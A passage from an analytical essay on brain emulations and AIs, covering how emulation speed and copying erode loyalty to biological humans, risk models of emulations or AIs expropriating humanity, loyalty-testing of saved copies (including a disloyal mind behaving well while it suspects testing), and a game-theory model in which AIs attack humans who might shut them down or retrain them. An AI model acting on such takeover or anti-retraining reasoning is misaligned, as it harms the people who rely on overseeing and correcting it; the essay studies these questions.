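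Family ties would also fade. A century after the scan, most of an emulation's living relatives would be people born since, and it would care about them only if they had got to know each other. Loyalty to biological humanity as a whole wouldn't fade in this way, but it is more of a principle than an attachment, and remembering a human childhood doesn't guarantee it. This loyalty would also be hard to check for before a scan. Until now, everyone who could betray humanity has belonged to it and needed the same air and food as everyone else, so a candidate's past behavior would be weak evidence of what they would do once they needed neither.

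## How would speed and copying change whom emulations side with?

An emulation's ties to biological humans would fade as it gained new experiences, so the fading would depend on subjective time, meaning time as a mind experiences it. At five times human speed, roughly the limit on today's AI chips, someone who became an emulation at 40 would have spent half their life as software after eight calendar years. At 1,000 times human speed, the typical speed in Hanson's forecast, they would reach that point in two weeks.

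### Conversation, memory and politics at two speeds

| | At human speed | At 5 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word of ordinary speech | 0.4 seconds | 2 seconds | 7 minutes |
| A ten-second answer | 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| An hour's meeting | 1 hour | 5 hours | 6 weeks |
| The other person's night's sleep | 8 hours | 40 hours | 11 months |
| The wait between weekly phone calls | 1 week | 5 weeks | 19 years |
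| The time between elections | 4 years | 20 years | 4,000 years |

At five times human speed, the emulated lawyer could still keep in touch with her daughter. A live call would be tedious because she would hear her daughter's words two seconds apart, but they could write to each other, or the lawyer could slow to human speed for an hour and give up the four extra hours she would otherwise have had. No longer growing older together would be a greater strain. While the daughter went from 30 to 40, her mother would live another 50 years.

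At 1,000 times human speed, the relationship could hardly continue. The lawyer would live through a decade in less than four days, and a thousand years between her daughter's birthdays. In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson expects emulations to feel nostalgia and gratitude toward biological humans but not much respect, which is how he says people think of their ancestors. That gratitude might stop emulations from robbing biological humans, but it is less likely to make emulations take risks for them.

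Human politics would also seem slower to emulations. If a parliament took two years to pass a law, an emulation at five times human speed would experience a ten-year wait, which would be frustrating but bearable. At 1,000 times, emulations would have to govern themselves, because a problem would be centuries old for them before any human government could respond. Hanson expects biological humans to make only modest adjustments during the em era, since they would live through days while a typical emulation lived through years. Most changes in their lives would come from outside human society, so they would usually be reacting to things emulations had already done.

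Fast emulations would find AIs easier to talk to than biological humans. Suppose an AI writes 50 words per second, about 20 times as fast as a person speaks. An emulation running at five times human speed would still experience that as four times as fast as ordinary speech. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would experience it as one word every 20 seconds, and would probably prefer the company of other emulations unless AIs became much faster too. But the first emulations would run at lower speeds, and there might be only a few dozen of them, so most colleagues who could keep up with them would be AIs.

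Working with AIs every day wouldn't make an emulation their ally, and might make it distrust them, because it would see how much they did that it couldn't check. Still, in any dispute it would hear the AIs' account at once, but would wait five subjective days for a reply that took biological humans one day.

### Emulations that run slowly

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that minds that often talk to each other would choose similar speeds, so emulations that dealt with biological humans would run at close to human speed. Speeds would therefore bunch at a few standard values. In *The Age of Em*, he suggests that each standard speed would be about eight times the one below, and that cities might divide into districts by speed. On that scale, the emulations that dealt with biological humans would be three or four steps below the typical emulation.

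These slow emulations would understand biological humans best, but they would have little power. Hanson expects fast emulations to be richer, to win arguments and to hold the top jobs. When minds of different speeds meet, the faster one can read the other more easily and hide its own reactions. During a ten-second silence, an emulation at 1,000 times human speed would have almost three hours to plan its next sentence. The more important a negotiation is, the more each side gains by sending somebody fast. A slow emulation could move briefly to faster hardware to talk to its bosses, but it would only be relaying messages for them to act on.

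Most of the very slow emulations in Hanson's forecast are retirees, who slow down to make their savings last longer. He compares them to ghosts, which people can talk to at a price but which know little about current affairs and have little influence. These retirees may be the best allies biological humans could find. Both groups would live on savings while contributing little, and both would depend on the survival of the same courts and banks. Hanson similarly says that retired emulations would be vulnerable in much the same ways as biological humans. A fast emulation that expected to slow down later would also have a selfish reason to protect slow people's property.

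But slow emulations are cheap only if computing is the main expense. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a mind running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing, while memory is a separate cost. An emulation must store its whole mind at any speed. The first emulations would need most of their chips for storage, so slowing one from five times human speed to human speed would save almost nothing and lose four-fifths of its work.

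Early emulations would therefore include few retirees and few slow specialists in human affairs. They would also need these specialists less, because an emulation limited to five times human speed could deal with biological humans itself.

### Caplan's 40 percent

Fast emulations would also have more time in which to turn against biological humans. In his longer review of Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), Bryan Caplan supposes that each generation of emulations has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. If each generation's chance is p and n generations pass in a calendar year, the chance that at least one of them does it is

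1 − (1 − p)^n.

Caplan puts the resulting risk at around 40% per calendar year. He doesn't say how long a generation is, but his figure fits generations of ten subjective years at 1,000 times human speed. A hundred generations would then pass in a year, and a 0.5% risk in each compounds to about 39% (1 − 0.995^100). Hanson expects the em era to last a year or two, and over two years the risk would be 63%.

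At five times human speed, a ten-year generation takes two calendar years, so half a generation passes each calendar year. The yearly risk is therefore 1 − 0.995^0.5, or about 0.25%. Over 50 years the risk reaches 12%, which is serious but leaves time to notice trouble and respond.

The answer also depends on what counts as a generation for emulations, which don't grow old. Hanson thinks they would stay competitive for up to a few subjective centuries before their minds became too inflexible to keep working. If a generation lasts 200 subjective years, only five generations pass in a calendar year at 1,000 times human speed, and Caplan's 0.5% risk per generation becomes a yearly risk of 2.5%.

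Caplan made up the 0.5%, so it is useful to work backwards from a target risk. To keep the yearly risk below 1% at 1,000 times human speed, each ten-year generation could have at most a 0.01% chance of expropriating humanity. That is about one expropriation every 100,000 subjective years. No system of property has lasted nearly that long, so Caplan's worry is hard to dismiss even for someone who rejects his starting figure.

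His formula treats the risk in each generation as independent, although generations that inherit the same laws and habits would tend to behave alike. Suppose there is a 90% chance that em society is stable and never robs anyone, and a 10% chance that it is unstable, with a 5% risk of robbery in each generation. The risk in the first generation is still 0.5% on average. But after 100 generations the total risk is only about 10%, because there is no risk if the society is stable.

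In his short assessment, also on Econlib, Caplan argues that the risk would grow, because within a few generations emulations would have their own identity and social circles, and they would vastly outnumber biological humans who owned most of the wealth and did no work. If the risk per generation doubled to 1% after the first ten generations, the total for the first year would be 62%. But emulations would have less to gain from robbery as biological humans' share of the wealth shrank. Once that share was only 1% of the world's wealth, taking all of it would make emulations about 1% richer.

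Speed would help emulations more with some kinds of attack than with others. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could plot for a subjective century in five weeks, but building robots or seizing a power station would still take ordinary physical time, and biological humans might cut off the electricity first. Emulations could change the records of who owns what at their own pace, so taking people's savings is the part of Caplan's fear that speed makes most plausible.

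Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had meant to offer less reassurance than Caplan thought. He had called a peaceful retirement for biological humans "a reasonable hope", which is different from telling them not to worry, and he could say little about what would follow the em era. In a further post on Econlib, Caplan wrote that his calculation implied biological humans would probably be wiped out a year into the era, and he asked Hanson what was wrong with it.

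That overstates his own result, since 39% is less than an even chance and people can lose their property without losing their lives. But Hanson doesn't give a lower number in his reply, or a reason to expect one. At 1,000 times human speed, no one could claim much more than a reasonable hope, unless shared laws gave emulations a lasting reason to respect property. At five times human speed, Caplan's calculation is a reason for caution over decades but not for expecting a sudden disaster.

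### Shulman's superorganisms

Copying could reverse much of the effect of speed on loyalty, because a backup preserves the old attachments. A copy of the lawyer restored from her first day as software would remember speaking to her daughter the week before the scan, no matter how many centuries her other copies had lived through.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that saved copies would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's aims. He starts from the fact that people work much better when they are fresh than when they are tired or bored. An employer could save an emulation's mind at regular intervals, find the moment when it worked best, and start a new copy from that moment for every short task. When the copy finished, the employer would delete it and give its hardware to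 the next one. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations that feared deletion would try to escape, so the method works best with those that don't fear it.

The same method could produce copies with known loyalties. The group would put one saved version through psychological tests and staged situations while watching directly how its software reacted. Every copy of that version would start with the same loyalties. Because experience might change them, the group would delete each copy after a short time, before its values could drift far, and replace it with a fresh one from the same saved state.

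Such testing would be affordable even for the first emulations. A thousand staged situations of one subjective hour each would cost about $8 million, compared with $350 million a year to keep one emulation running. It is less clear how much the tests would reveal, because Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulation and to be especially loyal as a result. A disloyal emulation would then behave well until it was sure that its chance to defect was real.

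Shulman doesn't think it would be hard to find people who would accept deletion. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks the person survives might see deletion as no great loss if a copy from the night before took over. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. A handful of such people would be enough, since each could be copied any number of times.

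Competition would then favour their groups over individuals who put themselves first. In the invented market for contract lawyers, an emulation earned $21,000 a year and spent $20,000 of it on hardware, power and cooling. If a superorganism got twice as much legal work from the same hardware, each of its members would bring in $42,000 at first. It could offer $30,000 for the hardware and still make a profit, but ordinary copies couldn't match that and would lose their places. Similarly, a country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them, both economically and militarily, and might drop the ban to keep up.

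Shulman's most alarming example is a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely, but the retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. If the attackers are individuals who care about their own survival, each faces a 90% chance of death and so has a strong reason not to strike. For a superorganism, losing 90% of its members would be much like the deletions it carries out every day, and it could replace them as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. If that hardware doubled every month, the population would recover in a little over three months.

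Biological humans would be in great danger on either side of such a war. If they were allied with the superorganism that attacked, they would face the same retaliation, and they would have no backups.

Superorganisms might also find it easier to keep treaties. Shulman imagines two countries that don't trust each other, each governed by copies from a different superorganism. They could form inspection teams with copies from both sides. The inspectors would search for violations and send out only short, public messages, and both sides would regularly restore them to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't pass on military secrets. He thinks many groups might join such arrangements until they formed a single world authority, which could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

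Hanson describes a related device in his TED talk. A copy of a president and a copy of a citizen go into a sealed "safe", where the president's copy explains a secret decision. The citizen's copy then sends out only a yes or no on whether the explanation was convincing. Biological humans can't use such a device because nobody can copy them. AIs could, so copying might make it easier for emulations to reach agreements with AIs than with biological humans. But an emulation would need to be sure that its copy had heard a good explanation, and a much cleverer AI might persuade the copy with a bad one.

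### Hanson's case for contracts

Hanson and Shulman both expect deletion to be routine, but they disagree about whether it requires devotion to a group. In an interview with MIT IDE, Hanson said that most emulations would be short-lived copies, or "spurs", that end or retire after a few hours. His TED talk describes an emulated plumber who remembers working two hours a day for 20 years, but each day a thousand copies of him did a two-hour job and only one lived to remember it. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three, though they would lose the chance to learn from their work.

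In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that maintaining shared values takes a lot of resources. An emulation's values may not sit in one small part of its mind that engineers can hold fixed while the rest learns. As copies adapt to different jobs, their values may change too, and finding and correcting every change could take a lot of work. He points out that a single brain or a small team often has closely shared values, while nations share values much less, even though doing so would help them a lot in war. Even complete agreement about aims doesn't guarantee good coordination.

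Restarting everyone from one saved version would avoid the drift but lose what the copies had learned. If one copy becomes an expert in tax law and another in shipping, there may be no way to merge their minds into a lawyer who knows both. The version that is best on average could be worse at each job than that job's specialist. Hanson also suspects that pushing people to be more loyal might make them less mentally agile, because evolution and culture have already been making them fit into loyal teams for a very long time.

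He thinks property, contracts and trade would provide most of the gains more cheaply. Before making a copy, an emulation could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. The copy would remember agreeing. This would select somewhat for people who accept such terms, but far less than total devotion would require. Emulations would also need property rights to protect them from other clans, and once those rights existed, applying them within a clan would take little extra effort.

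A reader of Hanson's post added that whether copies would die for each other depends on which values they share. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, none will die for the others, even though they all have the same values.

### Which jobs would produce loyal copies?

The two arguments apply to different kinds of work. Training a version of an emulation and testing its loyalty costs the same however many copies start from that version. If the cost is $50 million, that comes to $50 per copy for a million identical clerks, but $25 million each for two specialists. The specialists also lose more if somebody deletes them, because they keep learning things that no saved version contains.

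Loyalty would therefore be easier to secure in jobs that many copies do in the same way than in jobs that only a few do. Hanson comes close to this view in a note at the end of his post. He accepts that workers copied from the same highly trained emulation would share values more easily and coordinate a little better, but he sees no reason for this to extend much further.

Soldiers, police officers and guards do the kind of work that suits identical copies. Contracts are also weakest in a violent conflict, because two sides fighting over who controls the courts can't rely on a court to enforce them. Hanson is probably right about most of the emulation economy in peacetime, but Shulman's argument is stronger for the emulations that would do the fighting.

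But Shulman's claim that competition would make superorganisms dominant holds only if hardware is cheap. If there were only a few dozen emulations, no lineage could win by outbidding the rest. Their patrons would select among them instead, and could use Shulman's tests and saved states without waiting for market pressure. Emulations tested and restored this way might be very loyal to their patron without caring much about one another.

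### Clans as political blocs

As clans grew larger, fewer people's choices would decide which side emulations took. Suppose biological humans need the support of most emulations, all clans are the same size, and each clan independently has a 60% chance of supporting biological humans. With one clan, biological humans have a 60% chance of winning a majority, however many copies the clan contains. With nine clans the chance is 73%, and with 99 it is about 98%.

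Biological humans who expected most people to take their side would therefore want to scan many people. If they thought each clan had only a 40% chance of supporting them, the same arithmetic would favour having a single clan.

The timing of copying also matters. Suppose the lawyer promises her daughter that she will never help anyone seize people's homes, and 10,000 copies of her then start work. Every copy remembers making the promise. If AIs win her over first, perhaps by rescuing her from a cruel owner, every copy remembers that instead. If the AIs bribed her with $1 million before the copying, they would pay $100 per supporter. Afterward, they would have to persuade copies whose experiences had made them different from each other.

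Similar copies also share weaknesses. If AIs stole one copy, they could try versions of an argument on it thousands of times, restoring it after each failure, and then use the successful version on the rest of the clan. This method would be less likely to fool a clan whose members had become less alike, though such a clan would also be harder to lead.

Clans might hold together well in peacetime. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins, and he thinks clans would avoid situations where members had to argue or compete. In Extropy (1994), he noted that a large family of copies would have obvious candidates to represent it in a legislature. But he also thought that teams that worked well together might be copied as a unit. In many jobs, the members of a team would start and end their lives together and mostly socialise with each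 other. If their clans took different sides, the members might stay loyal to the team.

Alliances between clans could also be short-lived. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of em cities and firms. At 1,000 times human speed, a coalition that lasted ten subjective years would be over in less than four days, possibly soon after biological negotiators had reached an agreement with it.

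Voting rules would give clans more to disagree about. If every copy had a vote, a person could make thousands of copies just before an election. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among emulations, one participant suggested dividing a person's vote equally among their copies. Another suggested making copies wait to vote until they had diverged from the original, much as children wait until they are 18. But an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18 subjective years in under a week, and others warned that clans could design copies that didn't diverge.

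Another proposal would give faster minds more votes, since a four-year term would feel like 40 years to an emulation running at ten times human speed. A participant objected that this would give the rich more power, because they could afford to run faster. Hanson considers such a system feasible but says it would need intrusive monitoring.

Each voting rule would favour a different alliance. Large clans of slow, poor copies would want one vote per copy, while a small group of rich emulations would prefer votes weighted by speed. Biological humans and emulations that had never copied themselves would do best if copies had to share a single vote. On that issue, these emulations might vote with biological humans against the largest clans, even if the two groups had nothing else in common.

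## Could shared law keep peace among emulations, biological humans and AIs?

Voting rules and property titles protect weak groups only as long as strong groups respect them. AIs may one day be able to take everything biological humans own, and so might a large population of emulations. Hanson has argued since 1994 that neither would be likely to try if everyone lived under the same law.

### Why majorities rarely rob minorities

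Hanson uses a comparison of short and tall people to make two claims: robbing one group makes every other group fear its turn, and a group that lives mixed in with the rest is hard to rob. He develops both in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* by asking why nobody seizes the savings of retirees, who do no work and couldn't win a fight.

Organising such a seizure would take a lot of resources, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. One seizure would make the next easier, so everyone who took part would have to worry about being among the next victims. Retirees would hear about the plan early because they deal with so many people. They could retaliate against whoever proposed it, or suggest robbing somebody else instead.

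Hanson gives no numbers, but a simple model shows when the fear of being next is enough. Suppose the victims own a share s of all wealth, and the robbers divide it in proportion to what they already have. If the precedent gives each robber a chance q of later losing everything, then on average a robber ends up with

(1 − q) / (1 − s)

times their original wealth. Robbery is a bad bet whenever q is greater than s. If biological humans owned 1% of the world's wealth, an emulation would be foolish to help take it if doing so created a 2% risk of losing its own. But a group that was certain it would never be next would have a q of zero, and the argument would give it no reason to hold back.

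Hanson advises making the groups hard to separate. He wanted emulations to live and work among ordinary people and to borrow and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. His blog post *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that each group should settle its internal disputes through the institutions it uses with outsiders. Emulations that relied on a court to enforce their own contracts would have a reason to preserve it even when it ruled for a biological landlord.

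### Does the restraint depend on human feelings?

Fear of precedent is only one thing that protects retirees. Workers also love their parents, and most expect to retire themselves. AIs might have no such feelings or expectations, so the safety of retirees is weak evidence about how AIs would behave.

Assadi argues that respect for property was never a human instinct. In hunter-gatherer bands, a skilled hunter who refuses to share his kills faces ridicule, then ostracism and sometimes murder. Large societies adopted secure property because complex economies can't function without it, and he thinks a society of AIs would need it for the same reason. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would win any war over it. He accepts that affection for Alaskans is part of the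 reason, but thinks the main reason is that Americans would stop trusting that their own property was safe.

Assadi's main historical example is War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. He said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost nearly 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, which must account for some of the collapse. The Bolsheviks also took property from almost everyone, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when a majority robs one small, clearly marked group.

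The treatment of the Cherokees is a less reassuring precedent. Under President Andrew Jackson, the United States broke its treaties with them, took their land and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because it gave other tribes good reason to distrust American promises, which made later wars more costly. He doesn't suggest that white farmers began to fear for their own land. Everyone could tell the farmers from the tribes, so the precedent frightened only the tribes.

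*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a case in which robbery did cause wider economic damage but continued anyway. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent, seized everything they owned and spent the money on finding more victims. Foreign merchants couldn't recover loans from imprisoned borrowers, so they became reluctant to trade with anyone Portuguese. But the Inquisition kept the proceeds, while the whole country bore the cost of the lost trade.

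Assadi himself raises a counterexample. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population slowly lost most of its technology. The Europeans who arrived around 1800 found no authority to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a brief war and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. Assadi thinks this is the most plausible case in which it was rational for the robbers to take everything. He expects the future to differ in two ways. The technology gap in Tasmania was enormous, and the two peoples had never lived under one legal system, whereas humans and AIs would have shared one for years before the gap between them grew that wide.

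The Cherokees make me-too comfort of that sort hard to accept.

The Cherokee had signed treaties with the United States and adopted a similar system of government, but they lost their land anyway. Shared law protects a weak group best when others can't easily single it out, or when anyone who robbed it would also suffer.

### A ladder of AIs

Assadi expects many kinds of AI with different levels of ability. On AXRP, he imagined humans as the least capable group, followed by weak "A" AIs and then stronger "B" and "C" AIs. The A AIs would oppose robbing humans because they would be the next to be robbed.

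Daniel Filan, the host, replied that the robbers could draw the line between those who still did useful work and those who didn't, which would leave the A AIs safe. Assadi answered that A AIs would eventually become obsolete too, and would then live on savings as humans did. Even AIs that never expected to be robbed might hold back, because weaker AIs that felt threatened could refuse to work for the same pay. Filan also worried that even if each AI had only a small chance of starting a seizure, once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi agreed this was a concern, but thought AIs might police one another to prevent it.

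Assadi's argument is weaker if engineers can keep upgrading old AIs, because those AIs don't ever have to become obsolete. He asked why humans couldn't have upgrades too. Filan said that evolution didn't design the brain to be upgraded, and that scanning a brain wouldn't change its design. Assadi mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that people modified enough to stay useful would no longer be recognisably human. Assadi doesn't find that argument compelling, and his proposal works even if humans do nothing except own things.

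Emulations would be the first people to choose whether to accept upgrades to their own minds. An emulation that refused would soon be living on its savings, so it would need secure property as much as a biological human would. Accepting might let it keep its job, but its values could drift so far that it no longer cared what happened to biological humans.

Assadi puts the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Most of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that outgrows the rest of the economy so quickly that it needs nobody else.

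### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein reach a similar proposal with a different argument. They model humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting AIs down or retraining them. The payoffs in their model are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
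| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

AIs do better by attacking whatever humans do. If humans attack, attacking gets AIs 1,000 instead of 0, and if humans leave them alone, it gets them 5,000 instead of 3,000. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think current law creates it, because AIs are property that their owners may delete at will. Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has little more to lose.

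A right not to be deleted is a fragile remedy. Owners could still make AIs work for them. Suppose a successful attack on AIs is worth 5,000 to humans, and the law moves 1,500 of that to AIs that obey. The AIs then get more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But if a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no transfer could work, because the AIs need more than 1,000 and the humans more than 3,000. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that cost them money. An owner could even obey the law while giving an unwanted AI almost no hardware to run on.

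Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce millions of deals like this, though not a promise not to destroy humanity, because no courts would remain if it were broken. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking.

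Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these studies involved only humans, and advanced AIs might be able to do without their trading partners more completely than either side in these studies could.

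The model also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only of patient traders. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth

3 / (1 − δ),

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Someone who values each year 5% less than the year before would need about 85 trades a year. An emulation with the same impatience per subjective year would need about 430 a year at five times human speed, and about 85,000 at a thousand times. Fast minds would therefore have less reason to keep the peace with slow trading partners, unless the individual trades were very valuable.

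Trust matters too, because mutual attack remains stable even after trade becomes profitable. A side that expects an attack does better to strike than to sit still. If peaceful trade is worth V in total, and one side thinks the other will keep the peace with probability q, keeping the peace is the better choice when

q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000).

Each side must believe peace is more likely than not when V is 6,000, but a one-in-six chance is enough when V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting rights could also help here by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

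### Adding emulations as a third holder of rights

Salib and Goldstein's case for long-term safety depends on biological humans having something to sell. They argue that AIs short of chips might hire people to maintain servers, even if AIs could do the job better, because people can do it without using chips. If energy were the scarce resource, AIs would gain more by taking the power supply and letting people starve.

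An emulation uses both chips and energy, so this argument wouldn't protect it in either case. Contract rights are of little use to someone with nothing to sell, and an emulation's labor may not sell when the hardware it needs could run more than a thousand copies of an AI. An emulation that owned spare chips could rent them out, and one with a unique reputation might keep a few clients. The rest would have to rely on Assadi's argument that robbing anyone makes everyone less secure.

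Emulations might also strengthen the argument that shared law could keep peace. Assadi considers whether AIs might replace general property rights with rights for AIs only. Emulations would make such a rule harder to apply. For example, a woman who became an emulation might own a firm with AI partners and plan to leave her share to her biological grandchildren. Her partners couldn't take that share from the grandchildren without unsettling their own business.

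But emulations also make possible a new legal division, in which every mind that runs on a computer has property rights and no one else does. AIs could offer emulations this arrangement in return for help taking biological humans' wealth. If biological humans owned 20% of all wealth, taking it would make each emulation 25% richer. But helping would be a bad bet for an emulation that thought there was more than a 20% chance that the AIs would later exclude emulations too. Emulations should probably put the chance much higher, since they would be weaker than the AIs and running on valuable chips.

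### Would emulations and AIs share grievances?

Emulations might still join AIs in demanding better treatment from whoever owns their hardware. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, by the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad, lists ten ways makers could wrong a digital mind while trying to make it safe. They could create it for bad reasons, destroy it, make it suffer, deceive it, brainwash it, spy on it, exploit it, confine it, stunt its abilities, or deny it a political voice. Bradley and Saad think these dangers apply to emulations and also to advanced AIs, if those AIs can be wronged.

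Their imaginary emulation, Emma, suffers all ten. Her makers test her by letting her believe she has escaped, and they erase her memory when they dislike what she does. For unpaid office work, they restore her to a state in which she thinks she has just come back from a pleasant holiday.

An AI in her position might have many of the same complaints, but the two wouldn't want the same thing from every law.

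| Legal question | What an emulation would probably want | What an AI might want | Natural allies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | No deletion without consent | The same, if it cares about surviving | Yes |
| Editing | Protection from other people's changes | Protection from retraining | Yes |
| Mental privacy | Limits on reading its mind | Limits on reading its mind | Yes |
| Copying | A veto over who copies it | Freedom to copy itself | Partly |
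| Property | To keep what it owned before the scan | To own things for the first time | Partly |
| Citizenship | To keep its old status | A new status | No |

Limits on privacy and copying could still unite emulations and AIs. Salib and Goldstein advise against giving AIs broad rights to privacy, reproduction or self-improvement. AIs could use privacy to hide new abilities, and unlimited copying could let them outnumber humans many times over. Both concerns apply to emulations. Yet an emulation would remember having had these rights, and the US Supreme Court has called reproduction "one of the basic civil rights of man". Emulations and AIs could together challenge a law that withheld these rights from all software.

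AIs may not have any grievances, though. Bradley and Saad discuss a thought experiment about Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to want, above all else, to dive into the Sun and send back data. They doubt that creating it would be acceptable, and they point out that Emma's makers couldn't build in her values from the start and had to change them through long and often painful training. An emulation of an ordinary person would start out afraid of deletion, but a developer might train an AI not to mind it. The emulated lawyer would then struggle to recruit such AIs to a campaign against deletion.

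### Rights for former citizens

Emulations could instead claim rights on the grounds that they used to be biological humans. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley expects people who plan to become emulations to campaign for emulation rights while they are still alive. They would have votes, money and relatives at that stage, an advantage no AI has had.

This claim would not cover AIs. Salib and Goldstein note that courts already enforce contracts for foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote, so a country could give AIs private rights while treating emulations as full citizens. Emulations would have selfish reasons to like that arrangement, since AIs with votes could soon outnumber them and would already be competing with them for work and hardware.

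The narrower claim would probably be easier to win, since voters would only have to let their former neighbours keep what they had. But voters might not be generous, and Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence that people seldom grant costly rights out of kindness. In the earlier surveys by Laakasuo and colleagues, average approval of a scientist who moves his mind into a computer was close to the middle of the scale. Bradley and Saad cite the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey of American attitudes to AI, in which younger people were more concerned that language models might suffer. If those people stay concerned as they age, and feel the same about emulations, voters will become more sympathetic to both emulations and AIs, and emulations would then have less to gain from campaigning alone.

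I would expect most emulations to ask for citizenship first and to turn to AIs only if biological humans refused.

Biological humans would therefore have considerable influence over which side emulations took. Generic emulations like Emma are an exception. She was never a citizen, so she would have to rely on the broader claim that any mind of her kind deserves rights.

Leaving AIs out could also endanger emulations. Assadi warns that denying AIs all rights would give them an obvious reason to unite, and notes that slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people. In 1804, after the Haitian Revolution, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained in Haiti. If emulations had helped keep AIs in servitude, the AIs would probably see them as masters too.

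### One vote for a thousand copies

If emulations kept their citizenship, the law would have to decide how copying affected it. Under Dearnaley's rule, all emulations of a biological person share that person's one vote, and so does the original if the scan leaves them alive. Dearnaley doesn't say how they should divide the vote, but if 1,000 copies shared it equally, each would hold a thousandth.

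Suppose a country has a million biological voters and a million emulations, and the emulations are all copies of the same 50 people. If each copy had a vote, the emulations would hold half the votes. Under Dearnaley's rule, all the copies of one person would count as one vote, so the emulations would hold 50 votes out of 1,000,050, or about 0.005%.

Large clans would fiercely resist a rule that traces every vote to a biological birth, because each copy would pay taxes and obey the law, and two copies might disagree about everything after decades apart. AIs would also object, because the rule would permanently exclude them from voting. The rule could therefore push the largest clans and the AIs into an alliance.

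The rule would also be open to abuse. A thief who made 999 illegal copies of the lawyer would reduce her vote to a thousandth without her consent. The law could count only copies she had agreed to, but then the illegal copies, which would need protection most, would have no share of the vote.

Dearnaley applies the same rule to human rights, where it works much less well because people can't share a right not to be killed the way they can share a vote. If 1,000 copies shared a single set of rights, an owner might argue that deleting 999 violated nobody's rights as long as one survived. A country could avoid this by dividing votes among copies while giving each copy full protection from deletion, torture and theft.

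A reader of Dearnaley's essay doubted that emulations would get equal treatment, since most societies in history have excluded many people from power. Dearnaley replied that technology makes exclusion more dangerous, because a few angry people with the right skills can do enormous damage. The reader wondered whether this applied to emulations, since whoever ran the hardware could switch off troublemakers or copy them less often. That would be easy while emulations were few and lived in known data centres, so their legal rights would depend heavily on who controlled the hardware.

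## Could emulations supervise AIs for biological humans?

Whoever runs an emulation's hardware can decide what work it does, and some people who worry about AI risk would have emulations keep AIs safe. Biological humans would scan people they trust and run copies of them at high speed. Some copies would inspect AIs and block anything dangerous. Others would do alignment research, the study of how to build AIs whose goals reliably match people's goals.

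*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 online discussion of a plan by the researcher davidad, explains the appeal of emulation. Most ideas for making AI safer involve slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive, whereas emulation would run the same researchers faster. Davidad thought human emulations might be possible before 2040 with unlimited funding, and the discussion mentions a cost of about $500 billion over 15 years. OpenAI had a similar plan to build an automated alignment researcher, but a copy of a person might offer a better guarantee of good motives than a language model would.

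### Four reasons to trust an emulation

An emulated supervisor might be a known person, have human motives, think within predictable limits and have the public's trust. It could have some of these properties without the others.

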